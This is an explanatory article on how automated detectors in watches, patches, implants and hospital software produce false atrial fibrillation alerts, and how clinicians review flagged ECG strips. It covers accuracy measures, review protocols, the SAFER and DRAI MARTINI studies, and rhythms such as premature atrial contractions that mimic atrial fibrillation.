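# Clinician review of false atrial fibrillation alerts: how misclassified rhythms are identified and used

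## Atrial fibrillation, automated detection and why flags are reviewed

Atrial fibrillation (AF) is the most common sustained heart rhythm disorder. In AF, the atria, the two upper chambers of the heart, fire chaotically instead of contracting together. The European Society of Cardiology estimates in its current guideline (ESC, 2024) that 59.7 million people had AF in 2019, and that AF roughly doubles the risk of ischaemic stroke, the kind caused by a blocked artery. Anticoagulant drugs lower that risk, so doctors want to find AF early. But AF often comes and goes, and an episode may last a few minutes, cause no symptoms and end before the patient reaches an electrocardiogram (ECG) machine.

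Watches, adhesive patches, implants and hospital ECG software can now detect atrial fibrillation (AF) automatically. These tools go through days or years of heartbeats and label some stretches as AF. Each labelled recording or episode is called a flag, and a large share of flags are wrong. Letnes, Sellevold and colleagues (2025), in *Atrial fibrillation detection in endurance athletes vs non-athletes*, reviewed 3,041 flagged episodes from implanted monitors and found AF in 54% of them, even though every patient already had an AF diagnosis.

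A clinician therefore reads the flagged trace, following a set procedure, and decides whether it shows AF. If it does not, the clinician usually identifies what it does show, such as extra beats, a different atrial rhythm or electrical interference. This decision is called adjudication. Without it, a patient might start long-term treatment for a condition they do not have. Developers also use adjudicated recordings as reference labels for scoring a detector or training the next one.

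### What AF changes on an ECG

An ECG records the small voltages that reach the body's surface as electrical activation spreads through the heart. A normal beat starts in the sinus node, a cluster of pacemaker cells in the right atrium. Activation crosses both atria in a smooth wave, producing a low, rounded bump on the trace called the P wave. After a short delay at the atrioventricular node, the usual electrical connection between the upper and lower chambers, activation reaches the ventricles. Their thicker muscle produces a much taller spike, the QRS complex, and their recovery produces a broader hump, the T wave. The peak of the QRS complex is the R wave, and the time from one R wave to the next is the RR interval, which averages 800 milliseconds at 75 beats a minute.

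The current US guideline, *2023 Guideline for the Diagnosis and Management of Atrial Fibrillation* (Joglar, 2024), gives the atrial rate in AF as 300 to 500 a minute. No single wave crosses the atria, so the P wave disappears, and the baseline may show a fine, irregular ripple instead. The atrioventricular node lets only some of this activity through, at unpredictable moments, so the RR intervals lose any pattern. Both guidelines define AF by the missing P waves and irregular RR intervals together, but add that the ventricles beat irregularly only if the atrioventricular node is conducting. This matters for detectors because a patient with a complete block at the node can be in AF with a regular pulse.

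A standard 12-lead ECG, which views the heart from twelve angles, covers 10 seconds, but on single-lead and other monitoring devices the rhythm must usually last at least 30 seconds to count as AF. ESC describes the 30-second figure as a consensus "albeit with limited evidence" and lists its validation among the open research questions. Joglar defines AF without any minimum duration. Letnes and colleagues had their reviewers reject any episode in which the AF itself lasted under 30 seconds, even if the device had logged a longer one, so a few of their false positives may have been real but very brief AF.

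The guidelines agree that a human reader is needed. ESC gives its strongest grade of recommendation to physician review of an ECG before a definite diagnosis, and Joglar gives the same grade to visual interpretation by a clinician, whatever the device. That advice still stands in the United States, as the American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (August 2026), a summary of quality measures, is based on the 2023 guideline. The rule is strictest for a first diagnosis. For patients with established AF, it is reasonable, according to Joglar, to rely on the algorithm for the frequency and duration of episodes, with a periodic check for other rhythms.

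### Where flags come from

Most watches begin by using light to detect the pulse. *Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection* (Abdelrazik, Eldesouky and colleagues, 2025) describes this method, photoplethysmography, in which the watch shines light into the skin and a sensor measures how much comes back as each pulse changes the volume of blood in the vessels. From the pulses the watch derives a tachogram, a short series of beat-to-beat intervals. The tachogram contains only timing. It cannot show P waves because the sensor measures blood flow, not electrical activity, so the ESC does not accept an optical recording as confirmation of AF.

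A reviewer who receives an optical flag therefore needs a separate ECG, but the rhythm may change before it is recorded, so a normal ECG a week later does not prove that the flag was false. In the Apple Heart Study, which Abdelrazik and colleagues summarise, participants who received an irregular-pulse notification got an ECG patch by post. Only 34% of the 450 who returned usable recordings had AF on the patch, but when a notification coincided with a patch recording, the patch showed AF 84% of the time.

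Many watches can also record a single-lead ECG. The wearer touches the crown with a finger of the opposite hand and keeps still for 30 seconds while the watch measures the voltage between the two arms, equivalent to lead I of a 12-lead ECG. P waves are usually visible if the recording is clean. In *Clinical evaluation of a spot-check ECG for the diagnosis of atrial fibrillation*, three physicians judged whether P waves were present on traces from the wrist-worn Masimo W1, and their judgements agreed with the 12-lead ECG 97% of the time. However, arm movement quickly distorts the trace, and the software does not classify the rhythm in every recording. According to *Leveraging Apple Watch for Cardiovascular Care*, an Apple-funded guide for clinicians by O’Quinn, Desai and colleagues, the newer version of Apple's ECG app can return AF only at heart rates between 50 and 150 beats a minute, and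 otherwise reports a high or low rate. The app can also return "inconclusive" or "poor recording".

Holter monitors and patches record the ECG continuously. A Holter monitor uses several wired electrodes, typically for 24 to 48 hours, while a patch is a single-lead recorder that sticks to the chest for about two to four weeks. Software searches the whole recording and flags suspect stretches. P waves are generally visible in recordings from both devices, except where an electrode has come loose or muscle activity has obscured them.

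An implantable cardiac monitor (ICM) sits under the skin of the chest for years and stores episodes that meet its detection criteria. It can record for longer than the other devices, but it often shows atrial activity least clearly because its electrodes are only a few centimetres apart. Prakash, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Electrocardiogram Characteristics of Two Commercially Available Implantable Loop Monitors*, followed 30 patients whose Reveal LINQ monitor, made by Medtronic, had reached the end of its life. Surgeons replaced it with a BIOMONITOR III, a longer device from Biotronik, in the same spot. P waves were visible in 19 of the 30 patients with the LINQ and in 28 with the BIOMONITOR III. In two separate groups of 53 patients the proportions were lower, at 30% for the LINQ and 62% for the BIOMONITOR III. The samples were small and came from one centre, and every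 patient in the first comparison had the LINQ first. If a patient's trace never shows P waves, even in normal rhythm, a reviewer can infer very little about AF from their absence.

### How a detector decides

Nearly all conventional detectors start by finding the beats. They mark each R wave, usually identified as a steep deflection above some voltage, and calculate the RR intervals. Errors at this step affect all later steps. A missed beat turns two normal intervals into one long one, and a tall T wave counted as a beat splits one interval in two.

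The next step is to measure irregularity. *Accuracy of atrial fibrillation detection by an insertable cardiac monitor*, a study of the BIOMONITOR III, describes an interval as unstable if it differed from the previous one by more than 12%. After an interval of 800 milliseconds, for example, anything shorter than 704 or longer than 896 counted as unstable. If at least five of eight intervals were unstable in each of two consecutive windows, the device began a two-minute confirmation period. It dropped the episode if the rhythm settled during that period, with no more than three of 16 intervals unstable in each of two consecutive windows.

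That last step is a confirmation rule, a condition that an episode must meet before it becomes a flag. Apple's optical notification uses a different rule. O'Quinn and colleagues explain that the watch normally collects a tachogram about every two hours if the wearer is still. An irregular tachogram triggers more frequent collection, and the watch notifies the wearer once five or six tachograms within 48 hours are irregular. Two regular tachograms before that point reset the count.

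Some detectors also look for P waves. Abbott's Confirm Rx, an ICM, is a good example because Briosa e Gala, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *“Real‐world” performance of the Confirm Rx™ SharpSense AF detection algorithm*, set out its sequence in some detail. The algorithm works on a rolling window of 64 beats and applies three tests to the RR intervals, all of which an episode must pass:

- Irregularity. A Markov model, which represents how likely one kind of interval is to follow another, compares the observed sequence with known patterns from AF and from other rhythms.
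- Variance. The intervals must be widely spread. This test helps to exclude patterned rhythms such as bigeminy, in which every second beat comes early and the intervals alternate between short and long.
- Sudden onset. The change must be abrupt, as the start of AF usually is.

The algorithm checks for P waves only after this. It compares the shape and height of selected segments from the preceding 30 seconds, taken from where P waves should be. If it finds a consistent P wave, it rejects the episode; otherwise, it stores the episode as AF.

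Briosa e Gala and colleagues cite unpublished Abbott data in which the P-wave check cut false detections by 97% with no loss of sensitivity. In an earlier validation study of the algorithm without the check, 64% of flags were true. Removing 97% of the false ones would have raised that to about 98%. When Briosa e Gala and colleagues reviewed 16,230 flags from nine UK hospitals, 75% were true. The comparison is rough because the patients and minimum episode lengths differed, but it is a reason not to expect the company's figure in an ordinary clinic. The 54% that Letnes and colleagues found came from the same device.

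A neural network replaces most of these hand-written tests. Developers train it on many recordings with reference labels, adjusting its internal weights until its output matches the labels as closely as possible. It then gives each new recording a score, perhaps 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, and every recording that scores above a threshold chosen by the developer is flagged. The score is not necessarily a probability, and it does not show whether the network used P waves, RR intervals, or some quirk of the recordings that happened to accompany AF in the training data. When the Confirm Rx stores a false episode, an engineer can work out which of its tests failed to reject it. A network has no such list of tests, so the rhythm that a reviewer identifies is often the best clue to what went wrong.

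### Counting true and false flags

The standard accuracy measures are calculated from a table that compares the detector's output with the reference label. The counts below are invented and cover 1,000 recordings, 100 of which show AF.

| | Reference label: AF | Reference label: not AF | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 true positives | 90 false positives | 185 |
| Not flagged | 5 false negatives | 810 true negatives | 815 |
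| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of AF recordings that the detector flags, here 95 out of 100, or 95%. Specificity is the share of non-AF recordings that it leaves unflagged, here 810 out of 900, or 90%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are correct, here 95 out of 185, or 51%. A detector with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity can therefore be wrong in nearly half its flags. PPV also depends on how common AF is among the people monitored.

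Clinicians who review only flags see only the top row of the table, so they can calculate PPV but cannot tell how much AF the detector missed. Briosa e Gala and colleagues did not report sensitivity or specificity because their patients had no independent continuous recording, such as a Holter, to serve as the reference. The 88% sensitivity that O'Quinn and colleagues give for Apple's irregular-rhythm notification comes from a study in which participants also wore an ECG patch.

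Two counting choices can change the results considerably. The first is whether to pool all flags or average across patients. If one patient has 100 flags, 90 of them true, and another has 10 flags, one of them true, the pooled PPV is 83% but the average of the two patients' PPVs is 50%. In the UK data, the pooled PPV was 75% and the patient average was 67%. The second choice is how to count recordings that the software cannot classify. Abdelrazik and colleagues describe a test of a Samsung watch on 200 people in which sensitivity was 88% and specificity was 81% when unclassified ECGs counted as errors. Both rose to about 94% when those ECGs were excluded.

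### Why makers accept false flags

A manufacturer can usually reduce false positives by tightening the detection criteria, for instance by requiring a longer episode, but the detector then misses some true AF. A clinician can dismiss a false flag, but normally nobody reviews a missed episode, and the patient may go without treatment that would have prevented a stroke.

*High false positives found for Medtronic’s implantable AF detectors*, a conference report in The Hospitalist last updated in 2019, describes an Emory University study of stroke patients with Reveal LINQ monitors. Two electrophysiologists, cardiologists who specialise in heart rhythm, reviewed 166 flagged strips and judged 140 of them (84%) to be false positives. A Medtronic spokesman replied that the algorithm was "tuned to favor sensitivity" because manual review could rule out false positives afterwards, and added that the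 company's own data suggested a lower false-positive rate. Spencer Maddox, who presented the study, also opposed making the device less sensitive, as long as somebody rereads the strips.

The argument is weak because it depends on clinicians reviewing the flags. Review takes time, and Briosa e Gala and colleagues describe device clinics already strained by the volume of remote transmissions. Clinicians may also not review the flags at all. Robert Hart, a neurologist at McMaster University who co-moderated the session, told the audience that in practice clinicians almost always act on the device's report as it comes in.

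## How clinicians review a flagged recording

Before a clinician reviews a flagged recording, someone has to decide which recordings need human review, what the reviewer will see, which answers the form allows and who makes the final decision in doubtful cases. Research teams usually set these rules in a written protocol. In ordinary clinics, these choices depend more on staffing and the number of recordings received.

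### Which recordings reach a reader

Screening programmes have to select which recordings clinicians review because healthy people produce so many. SAFER, a UK research programme, is testing whether screening older people for AF prevents strokes. In its 2019 feasibility study, 2,141 people aged 65 and over held a small recorder between their thumbs for 30 seconds, four times a day, for one to four weeks. They made 162,515 single-lead ECGs. Software sorted the recordings by signal quality and rhythm, a nurse corrected its mistakes, and two cardiologists read the recordings of people who might have AF.

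Pandiaraja, Brimicombe and colleagues (2020), in *Screening for Atrial Fibrillation*, estimated how many reviews this took and how many the programme could have skipped by sending fewer kinds of recording to the nurse:

| Recordings sent for review | Nurse's reviews | Reviews by each cardiologist | Total reviews | AF patients found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal rhythm or poor signal | 20,155 | 5,005 | 30,165 | 54 |
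| Any abnormal rhythm | 15,421 | 4,570 | 24,561 | 54 |
| Irregular, or fast and regular | 11,975 | 3,299 | 18,573 | 54 |
| Irregular only | 11,748 | 3,198 | 18,144 | 53 |

Reviewing only irregular or fast regular recordings would have cut the number of reviews by 38% and still found every patient with AF. Reviewing only the irregular recordings would have saved another 429 reviews but missed one patient, whose AF the software had classed as a fast regular rhythm. These calculations are retrospective and include only 54 patients with AF. In a group that size, a rule that misses one AF patient in 100 would more likely than not miss nobody.

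Adeniji, Brimicombe and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritising electrocardiograms for manual review*, tried ranking the remaining recordings so that readers would see the likeliest AF first. Their model used only the timing of the beats:

log-odds of AF = 3.8 + 0.033 × RR variability (%) − 0.0055 × mean RR interval (ms)

With the median values for AF recordings (16.5% and 723 milliseconds), the formula gives log-odds of 0.37, or a probability of 59%. With the median values for the other recordings (14.3% and 870 milliseconds), it gives log-odds of −0.51, or a probability of 37%. These probabilities are close, so timing alone does not separate the two groups well.

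A reader who followed the ranking and stopped at each patient's first AF recording would have needed 74% fewer reviews for the patients with AF. The total would have fallen by only 3%, because nearly everyone screened was free of AF and the reader still had to review all their recordings. Discarding the lowest-scoring recordings reduced the total more. One cut-off removed 28% of reviews without missing any patients with AF, and a stricter one removed 53% but missed two of the 48. With no ranking, the programme needed 214 reviews for each patient diagnosed. Adeniji and colleagues quote an estimate of 20 seconds per review, which works out to about 70 minutes of reading per diagnosis.

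SAFER's main trial has since randomised about 89,000 people. Mant, Dymond and Williams (2026) report in *SAFER* that they advised those reading the trial's recordings to ignore poor-quality ones. They hope to publish the results in 2028.

Studies of detector accuracy, by contrast, select recordings to get a fair sample, which a few patients with hundreds of flags can skew. Letnes and colleagues therefore reviewed at most 50 episodes from most patients. Bisignani, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Implantable cardiac monitors*, took every patient's first flagged strip, then every patient's second, and so on until they had 500 of each type. Full memory can also distort the sample, because reviewers cannot judge an episode with no stored trace. Some of the Norwegian patients had so many episodes that their monitors ran out of space.

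### What readers see and what they can answer

Researchers try to keep the software's classification from the reader, since it could influence a close decision. They cannot do this when every recording in the queue was flagged as AF, unless someone mixes in other recordings. In *High Specificity Wearable Device With Photoplethysmography and Six-Lead Electrocardiography* (2022), Bacevicius, Abramikas and colleagues tested a wrist-worn device on people with AF, people in normal rhythm and people with frequent extra beats. Their cardiologists did not know which group a trace came from. They read the wrist traces and the simultaneous Holter traces as separate sets, so the better recording could not help them interpret the other.

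Clinic staff often know the patient's age and why a doctor ordered the monitoring. Using this information is reasonable in patient care, because the same ambiguous trace is more likely to be AF in an 80-year-old than in a 25-year-old. However, a reference label made this way partly reflects what the reviewer expected to find.

The web portal that Letnes and colleagues used gave readers fairly simple tools: a magnified view of the trace, a way to measure intervals and a scatterplot of the beat intervals over time. Magnification makes faint P waves easier to see. Interval measurement replaces the metal callipers that cardiologists once used on paper traces. A small bump that comes 160 milliseconds before every QRS complex is probably a P wave and not noise. On the scatterplot, a steady rhythm forms a narrow band, AF forms a shapeless cloud, and a rhythm in which every second beat comes early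 forms two bands.

Review forms differ in how much detail they collect. In the SAFER feasibility study, the cardiologists chose between AF, non-AF and "cannot exclude AF". In *Reliability of single-lead electrocardiogram interpretation to detect atrial fibrillation*, Hibbitt, Brimicombe and colleagues (2024) explain that AF had to fill the whole 30-second trace, or all of its readable part. The cardiologists had no other formal definition. Bacevicius and colleagues offered AF, sinus rhythm (the heart's normal rhythm) and "cannot be concluded". Both forms are good enough for scoring a detector, but neither records what caused it to misclassify a rhythm.

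Reviewers using the Norwegian form marked each false positive with one or more of eight findings: artefact, atrial flutter, supraventricular tachycardia (a fast rhythm that starts above the ventricles), premature supraventricular beats, premature ventricular beats, sinus arrhythmia, pause or other. They added a comment if the device had missed beats or counted extra ones.

In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014), four nurse scientists judged 12,671 heart rhythm alarms from intensive care, using a written table of what would prove each type of alarm true or false. For example, an alarm for a stopped heart was false if any of the seven ECG leads showed a QRS complex or if the patient's arterial pressure had not dropped. The nurses took a 10-week ECG course and a three-hour certification class, and met every week to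 discuss difficult cases. The study did not include AF alarms. Its method could be adapted for them, but reviewers of AF flags seldom have anything like an arterial pressure reading to check the ECG against.

### Reading one strip

Suppose a chest patch has flagged a 40-second strip as AF. The strip and its measurements are invented, but the order of the review steps is typical.

The reader first checks signal quality. Muscle activity has blurred the first three seconds, but the other 37 are clean, which is enough to judge a rhythm under a 30-second rule. If noise had covered half the strip, the reader might have stopped here and marked it unreadable.

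The reader next checks the software's beat marks. One mark is on a tall T wave and splits an 820-millisecond interval into two false ones of 310 and 510 milliseconds, so the reader ignores it. The software has not missed any beats.

The reader then magnifies the trace to look for P waves. A P wave of nearly constant shape precedes most QRS complexes by 160 milliseconds, which is evidence against AF. A few beats come early, and each has a P wave of a slightly different shape on the tail of the previous T wave.

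The intervals are irregular, but they follow a pattern. One stretch runs 820, 810, 830, 560, 960, 820 and 815 milliseconds. The rhythm keeps returning to about 820 milliseconds, and each short interval comes just before a long one. The early beats have QRS complexes as narrow as the rest, so these beats probably started in the atria rather than the ventricles.

This strip shows no AF, so the reader has no episode to measure. If the P waves had disappeared and the intervals had lost any pattern for the last 12 seconds, the reader would have measured that stretch but still rejected the flag under a rule that requires at least 30 seconds of AF.

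The reader therefore rules the recording "not AF", which makes the flag a false positive. On the Norwegian form, the reader would mark premature supraventricular beats and add a comment about the miscounted T wave. The SAFER form would record only "non-AF", so an engineer who saw the label later would not learn about the premature beats or the miscounted T wave.

### Three ways to settle doubtful cases

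The scheme that takes the least clinician time uses one reader, who passes doubtful cases to someone else. SAFER adopted it after the feasibility study. According to the pilot trial's protocol, *Cluster randomised controlled trial of screening for atrial fibrillation*, a cardiologist or cardiac technician reads each flagged trace, and another cardiologist reads it only if there is uncertainty. Letnes and colleagues used a version with up to three readers, and only 4% of episodes needed a second reading. The drawback of this scheme is that a trace gets no second reading if the first reader is confident but wrong.

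Having two people read every recording independently can catch mistakes that a single reader would miss, but it roughly doubles the work. Bisignani and colleagues used two physicians and settled disagreements by adding a third and taking the majority vote. They needed the third physician for 64 of 2,000 strips, for a total of 4,064 readings. If the first two readers make the same mistake, it will go unnoticed. When there are more than two possible answers, three readers could each give a different one, so the protocol should include a way to resolve a three-way split.

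In the SAFER feasibility study, two cardiologists independently gave each of 190 people an overall diagnosis and could label individual recordings as they went. One labelled 1,996 recordings and the other 4,411. Neither had to continue once they had reached a diagnosis, so they may have relied on different recordings from the same person.

A consensus panel is the most expensive of the three schemes. Its members read each strip alone, then discuss their differences until they agree. Discussion can bring out a detail that only one member noticed and that would be lost in a majority vote. It can also let a senior or persuasive member sway the others, and the final label does not show which of these led to the agreement.

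### The DRAI MARTINI study

Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues (2025) used 17 consensus panels in the DRAI MARTINI study, reported in *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography*. When a patient wears an ECG recorder for days or weeks, a technician normally goes through the recording and selects episodes for a physician to see. The study tested whether an AI model, DeepRhythmAI, could do this instead, in which case no one would look at most of the recording.

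The recordings came from 14,606 US patients whose doctors had ordered monitoring between 2016 and 2019, and averaged 14 days per patient. During routine clinical work, 167 certified technicians had already labelled them beat by beat, with help from older software that compares the shapes of beats. DeepRhythmAI, which was not trained on these recordings, then labelled all of them.

The 211,010 days of ECG were too much to adjudicate in full, so a script searched patients' recordings in random order and cut out 34-second strips in which the AI, the technician or both had marked an arrhythmia. It took at most one strip per patient for each method and type of rhythm. The target was 500 strips for each of five critical arrhythmias, including AF lasting at least 30 seconds, and 250 for each less serious type. The script also added strips of normal rhythm and unreadable signal so that panel members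 could not assume every strip contained a serious problem. The panels received 5,235 strips, 2,236 of them selected as critical arrhythmias.

Each panel had three members, at least two of them board-certified cardiologists. The members did not know why the script had chosen a strip or how the AI and the technician had labelled it. Each member labelled every beat independently, and the panel then resolved all differences. Four of the investigators (Johnson, Måneheim and colleagues) write in a blog post about the study that this work took each member over 30 hours, or more than 1,500 hours in total. That is about 17 minutes of expert time per strip.

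The blinding was incomplete because the strips already carried marks showing where DeepRhythmAI had detected each QRS complex, though not the type of beat. Panel members could move these marks or add missing ones, but because they started from the AI's beat detection, they may have missed some of its sensing errors.

An AF label from the AI or the technician counted as correct only if it matched the panel's labels over at least 80% of the episode, in both beat type and duration. If the panel marked AF throughout a 34-second strip, for example, the label had to cover at least 27 seconds. A label could therefore be correct even if it differed from the panel's on a few beats within a long run of AF. A "false positive" might also contain some AF, if the panel found it in only part of the strip.

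These are the results for AF of 30 seconds or more:

| | DeepRhythmAI | Technicians |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 99.1% | 90.5% |
| Specificity | 96.9% | 98.4% |
| PPV | 82.3% | 88.9% |
| True positives per 1,000 patients | 124.4 | 114.7 |
| False positives per 1,000 patients | 26.7 | 14.3 |
| Missed AF per 1,000 patients | 1.1 | 12.0 |

Using the AI in place of technicians would find AF in about 10 more patients per 1,000 and produce about 12 more false positives. The evidence for the additional detections is stronger than the evidence for the additional false positives. The 95% confidence intervals for sensitivity do not overlap (97.7–100% for the AI and 86.8–94.0% for the technicians). The intervals for PPV do overlap, and Johnson and colleagues describe the two PPVs as similar.

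Across all five critical arrhythmias, the AI's sensitivity was 98.6% and the technicians' was 80.3%. The AI missed 3.2 diagnoses per 1,000 patients, and the technicians missed 44.3. But the AI raised more false alarms, with 12 per 1,000 days of recording compared with the technicians' 5. AF was one of the rhythms the technicians detected better. They missed a much larger share of the longer episodes of ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm from the lower chambers, but the AI's PPV for that rhythm was only 27%.

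A missed diagnosis counted only if one method missed every AF episode in a patient's recording and the other found at least one. If both methods missed a patient's AF, it did not count, so both sensitivities may be too high. The script also took at most one AF strip per method from each patient, so a patient with 40 false AF episodes could add only one to the false-positive count. A physician receiving the AI's reports might therefore see more false episodes than the figure of 27 per 1,000 patients suggests.

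Medicalgorithmics, which makes both DeepRhythmAI and the recorder, supplied the technology, prepared the data and provided statistical analyses for the study. Current and former employees built the model and wrote the script that chose the strips, and one employee carried out the analyses with Johnson. Johnson sat on one of the panels and receives consulting fees from the company. According to the paper's acknowledgements, Johnson designed the study independently before those payments began, but the paper's list of contributions also credits three current or former employees with the design. However, the steering committee included no company employees and met without them, the analysis followed a plan fixed in advance, and the company did not suggest changes to the draft. The company's involvement does not show that the results are wrong, but it would be worth having a group with no ties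 to the company repeat the study. Whether the AI is safe to use without technicians depends on more than its accuracy.

### Review in an ordinary clinic

Routine review is much faster. Bisignani and colleagues timed nine trained reviewers at five hospitals reading strips from implantable monitors. The reviewers averaged 105 strips an hour, or 34 seconds per strip, including the time to switch between patients. One person usually decides without consulting a panel.

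Reading speed varied between hospitals, from 27 to 150 strips an hour. The two slowest sites were the only ones where a physician read the strips, at roughly 100 and 135 seconds each, but these two physicians read only 95 strips between them. *Clinical practice of continuous rhythm monitoring after embolic stroke of undetermined source*, which estimates the workload of monitoring stroke patients, assumes that an experienced physician takes two minutes to assess, interpret and report each episode. The nurses and technicians may have been faster because they had more practice, or because they looked less closely. It is unclear which, because nobody checked the routine readings against a reference.

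Many clinics divide the work by seniority. Seiler, Biundo and colleagues (2021), in *Clinic Time Required for Remote and In-Person Management of Patients*, observed 11 clinics in the United States and Europe and found that most had a nurse or technician review each transmission first and refer some to a senior clinician. *Remote Monitoring* describes a hospital in Rovereto, Italy, where trained nurses handle the alerts and a doctor is available for two hours every afternoon. This resembles the one-reader scheme in research, but nurses are probably less likely to ask for help when the doctor's time is short. Clinics also have less reason than researchers to record why a flag was false, because once AF is ruled out, the exact cause may make no difference to treatment.

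Estimates of the total workload differ widely. Bisignani and colleagues counted 147 strips per patient per year, which take 83 minutes to review at 34 seconds each. Seiler and colleagues estimated that remote review of an implantable monitor takes 6.7 hours per patient per year in Europe and 8.4 in the United States, five or six times as long. Much of the difference comes from what each team timed. Seiler and colleagues measured 11 to 13 minutes of staff time per transmission, including documentation, scheduling and billing, and assumed 36 to 39 transmissions a year. Bisignani and colleagues timed only the screening of strips and left out any contact with patients. Both teams included employees of device makers, Medtronic for Seiler and Biotronik for Bisignani. The Seiler estimate is more useful for deciding how many staff a clinic needs, since the Bisignani estimate mainly reflects reading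 time.

To reduce the workload, Biotronik uses a second algorithm, SmartECG, which checks the strips after the implant has sent them and marks those it classifies as false. Bisignani and colleagues calculated that ignoring every marked strip would cut yearly reading time per patient from 83 minutes to 48. Judged against their physicians' rulings, the filter wrongly rejected five of 114 true AF strips (4.4%). Across all the arrhythmias it checks, it rejected 15 true strips, each from a different patient. In 12 of those patients, it accepted another strip of the same arrhythmia either earlier or within three days, so a reviewer could still have made the diagnosis.

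## Atrial tachycardia, flutter and extra atrial beats

Many of the AF flags that reviewers reject show another rhythm that starts in the atria. These rhythms are organised, meaning that one spot, a few spots or a single circuit activates the atria, and each activation leaves a distinct wave on the ECG. Detectors confuse these rhythms with AF because the rhythms can make the heartbeat irregular, and their atrial waves are small and often overlap with larger waves.

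*Irregular, narrow-complex tachycardia* (Hoevelmann, Viljoen and Chin, 2018) compares the ECG signs of AF, flutter and multifocal atrial tachycardia. The table below adds premature atrial contractions (PACs) and ordinary atrial tachycardia (AT). The AT rate comes from a Japanese guideline, *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias*, and the AF range also includes Joglar's slightly lower figure.

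| Rhythm | Atrial waves | Atrial rate per minute | RR intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AF | Irregular ripple, no P waves | 300–600 | Irregular, no pattern |
| Flutter | Identical waves, no flat baseline between them | 240–360 | Regular if conduction is fixed, otherwise irregular |
| AT | One abnormal P-wave shape | 100–250 | Regular if conduction is fixed, otherwise irregular |
| Multifocal AT | At least three P-wave shapes, flat baseline between them | Over 100, usually under 130 | Irregular, no pattern |
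| Normal rhythm with PACs | Normal P waves, plus early ones of a different shape | Normal | Steady except around the early beats |

### Premature atrial contractions

A PAC occurs when atrial cells outside the sinus node fire before the next normal beat is due. Because the activation starts in an unusual place, the P wave has a different shape. The activation then usually passes through the atrioventricular node and produces a QRS complex like the others. It also reaches the sinus node and resets it, so the next normal beat comes late.

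Suppose the sinus node fires every 800 milliseconds and a premature atrial contraction (PAC) arrives after 520. The node starts a new 800-millisecond cycle, and the activation takes perhaps another 160 milliseconds to travel into the node and out again, so the next interval is 960. A single PAC thus changes the interval abruptly three times, from 800 to 520, then to 960, then back to 800. All three changes exceed the BIOMONITOR III's 12% limit for a stable interval. Two PACs can make six of the eight intervals in a window unstable, and the device requires only five.

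In the study by Bacevicius and colleagues, the optical detector produced seven false positives, all in the group with frequent early beats. Four were in people with mostly PACs and three in people with mostly premature ventricular beats. These seven people had a median of 13.2 early beats a minute, compared with 5.6 in the rest of the group. None had frequent bigeminy or trigeminy (every third beat early), although about a quarter of the group did. The algorithm includes a step to suppress bigeminy, so early beats that follow a pattern may be easier to filter out than scattered ones, but with only seven errors, the absence of these patterns among the false positives could be due to chance.

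To identify a PAC, the reader looks for its P wave, which often falls on the T wave of the previous beat and makes it look taller, more pointed or notched. Comparing that T wave with those before ordinary beats usually shows the difference. Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019), in *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, reproduce an ECG from Swedish primary care that the software had labelled AF. Small P waves precede most of the QRS complexes, and the irregularity comes from a short run of early beats and a single PAC. The P waves are clearest in V1, a lead recorded beside the breastbone, which is not available from a watch that records only lead I.

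If a PAC reaches the atrioventricular node while the node is still recovering from the previous beat, the node blocks it and no QRS complex follows. A detector that measures only RR intervals then registers an unexplained pause. In the example above, a blocked PAC that fired after 360 milliseconds would leave a gap of about 1,320 milliseconds. A mixture of conducted and blocked PACs can give intervals of roughly 520, 800, 960 and 1,320 milliseconds in no obvious order, which looks very much like AF. The reader should check the T wave just before each pause for a hidden P wave.

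Runs of early atrial beats (PACs) are harder to classify. Bacevicius and colleagues show a short burst of fast, irregular beats that they call an atrial run, but they say it "may also be called" micro-AF. They define micro-AF as a sudden, irregular tachycardia of at least five consecutive beats from above the ventricles, with no P waves, lasting less than 30 seconds. If AF must last at least 30 seconds to count, the alert is false under either name. But labelling the burst "PACs" suggests that the detector confused two rhythms, whereas labelling it "micro-AF" suggests that it found the right rhythm in an episode that was too short.

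PACs and AF also occur together, because a PAC can set off AF. Joglar cites a study of 100 patients undergoing ablation around the pulmonary veins, where many PACs start. PACs triggered 41 episodes of AF in 22 patients. A reader who finds PACs at the start of a strip still has to check the rest for AF.

### PACs and AF with the same variability

These two invented recordings have almost identical summary statistics:

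| | RR intervals (milliseconds) | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording A | 800, 520, 960, 810, 530, 950, 790, 510, 970 | 760 | 193 |
| Recording B | 690, 1010, 560, 850, 480, 730, 1060, 620, 840 | 760 | 197 |

A detector that used only the mean and the spread could not separate the two recordings. The 12% rule could not separate them either, because in both recordings every interval differs from the previous one by more than 12%.

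The order of the intervals is more informative. Recording A repeats a cycle of about 800, 520 and 960 milliseconds, and each interval varies by at most 20 milliseconds across cycles. Recording B has no repeating cycle. It contains some short intervals followed by longer ones, such as 560 then 850 milliseconds, but this happens by chance in AF, so a single short-long pair is weak evidence against AF.

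The reader then checks the P waves. In recording A, a P wave of constant shape comes 160 milliseconds before each normal QRS complex. If the early beats conduct at the same speed, their P waves should appear about 360 milliseconds after the previous R wave (520 minus 160). This would place them on the T wave, and every third T wave has a notch there. In recording B, no wave appears at a fixed distance before the QRS complexes, and the baseline ripples irregularly.

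Recording A is therefore normal rhythm with every third beat early, and recording B is consistent with AF if it lasts long enough. If the device showed no atrial activity, the reader would have to rely on timing. Nine intervals would be too few for much confidence, but over several minutes a scatterplot of recording A would form three bands instead of a cloud.

### Atrial tachycardia

In AT, one spot outside the sinus node fires repeatedly and sets the heart's rhythm. According to Joglar, the cells there may fire spontaneously, they may fire again in response to the previous beat, or activation may circulate in a very small loop. Every activation starts in the same place, so the P waves all have the same abnormal shape.

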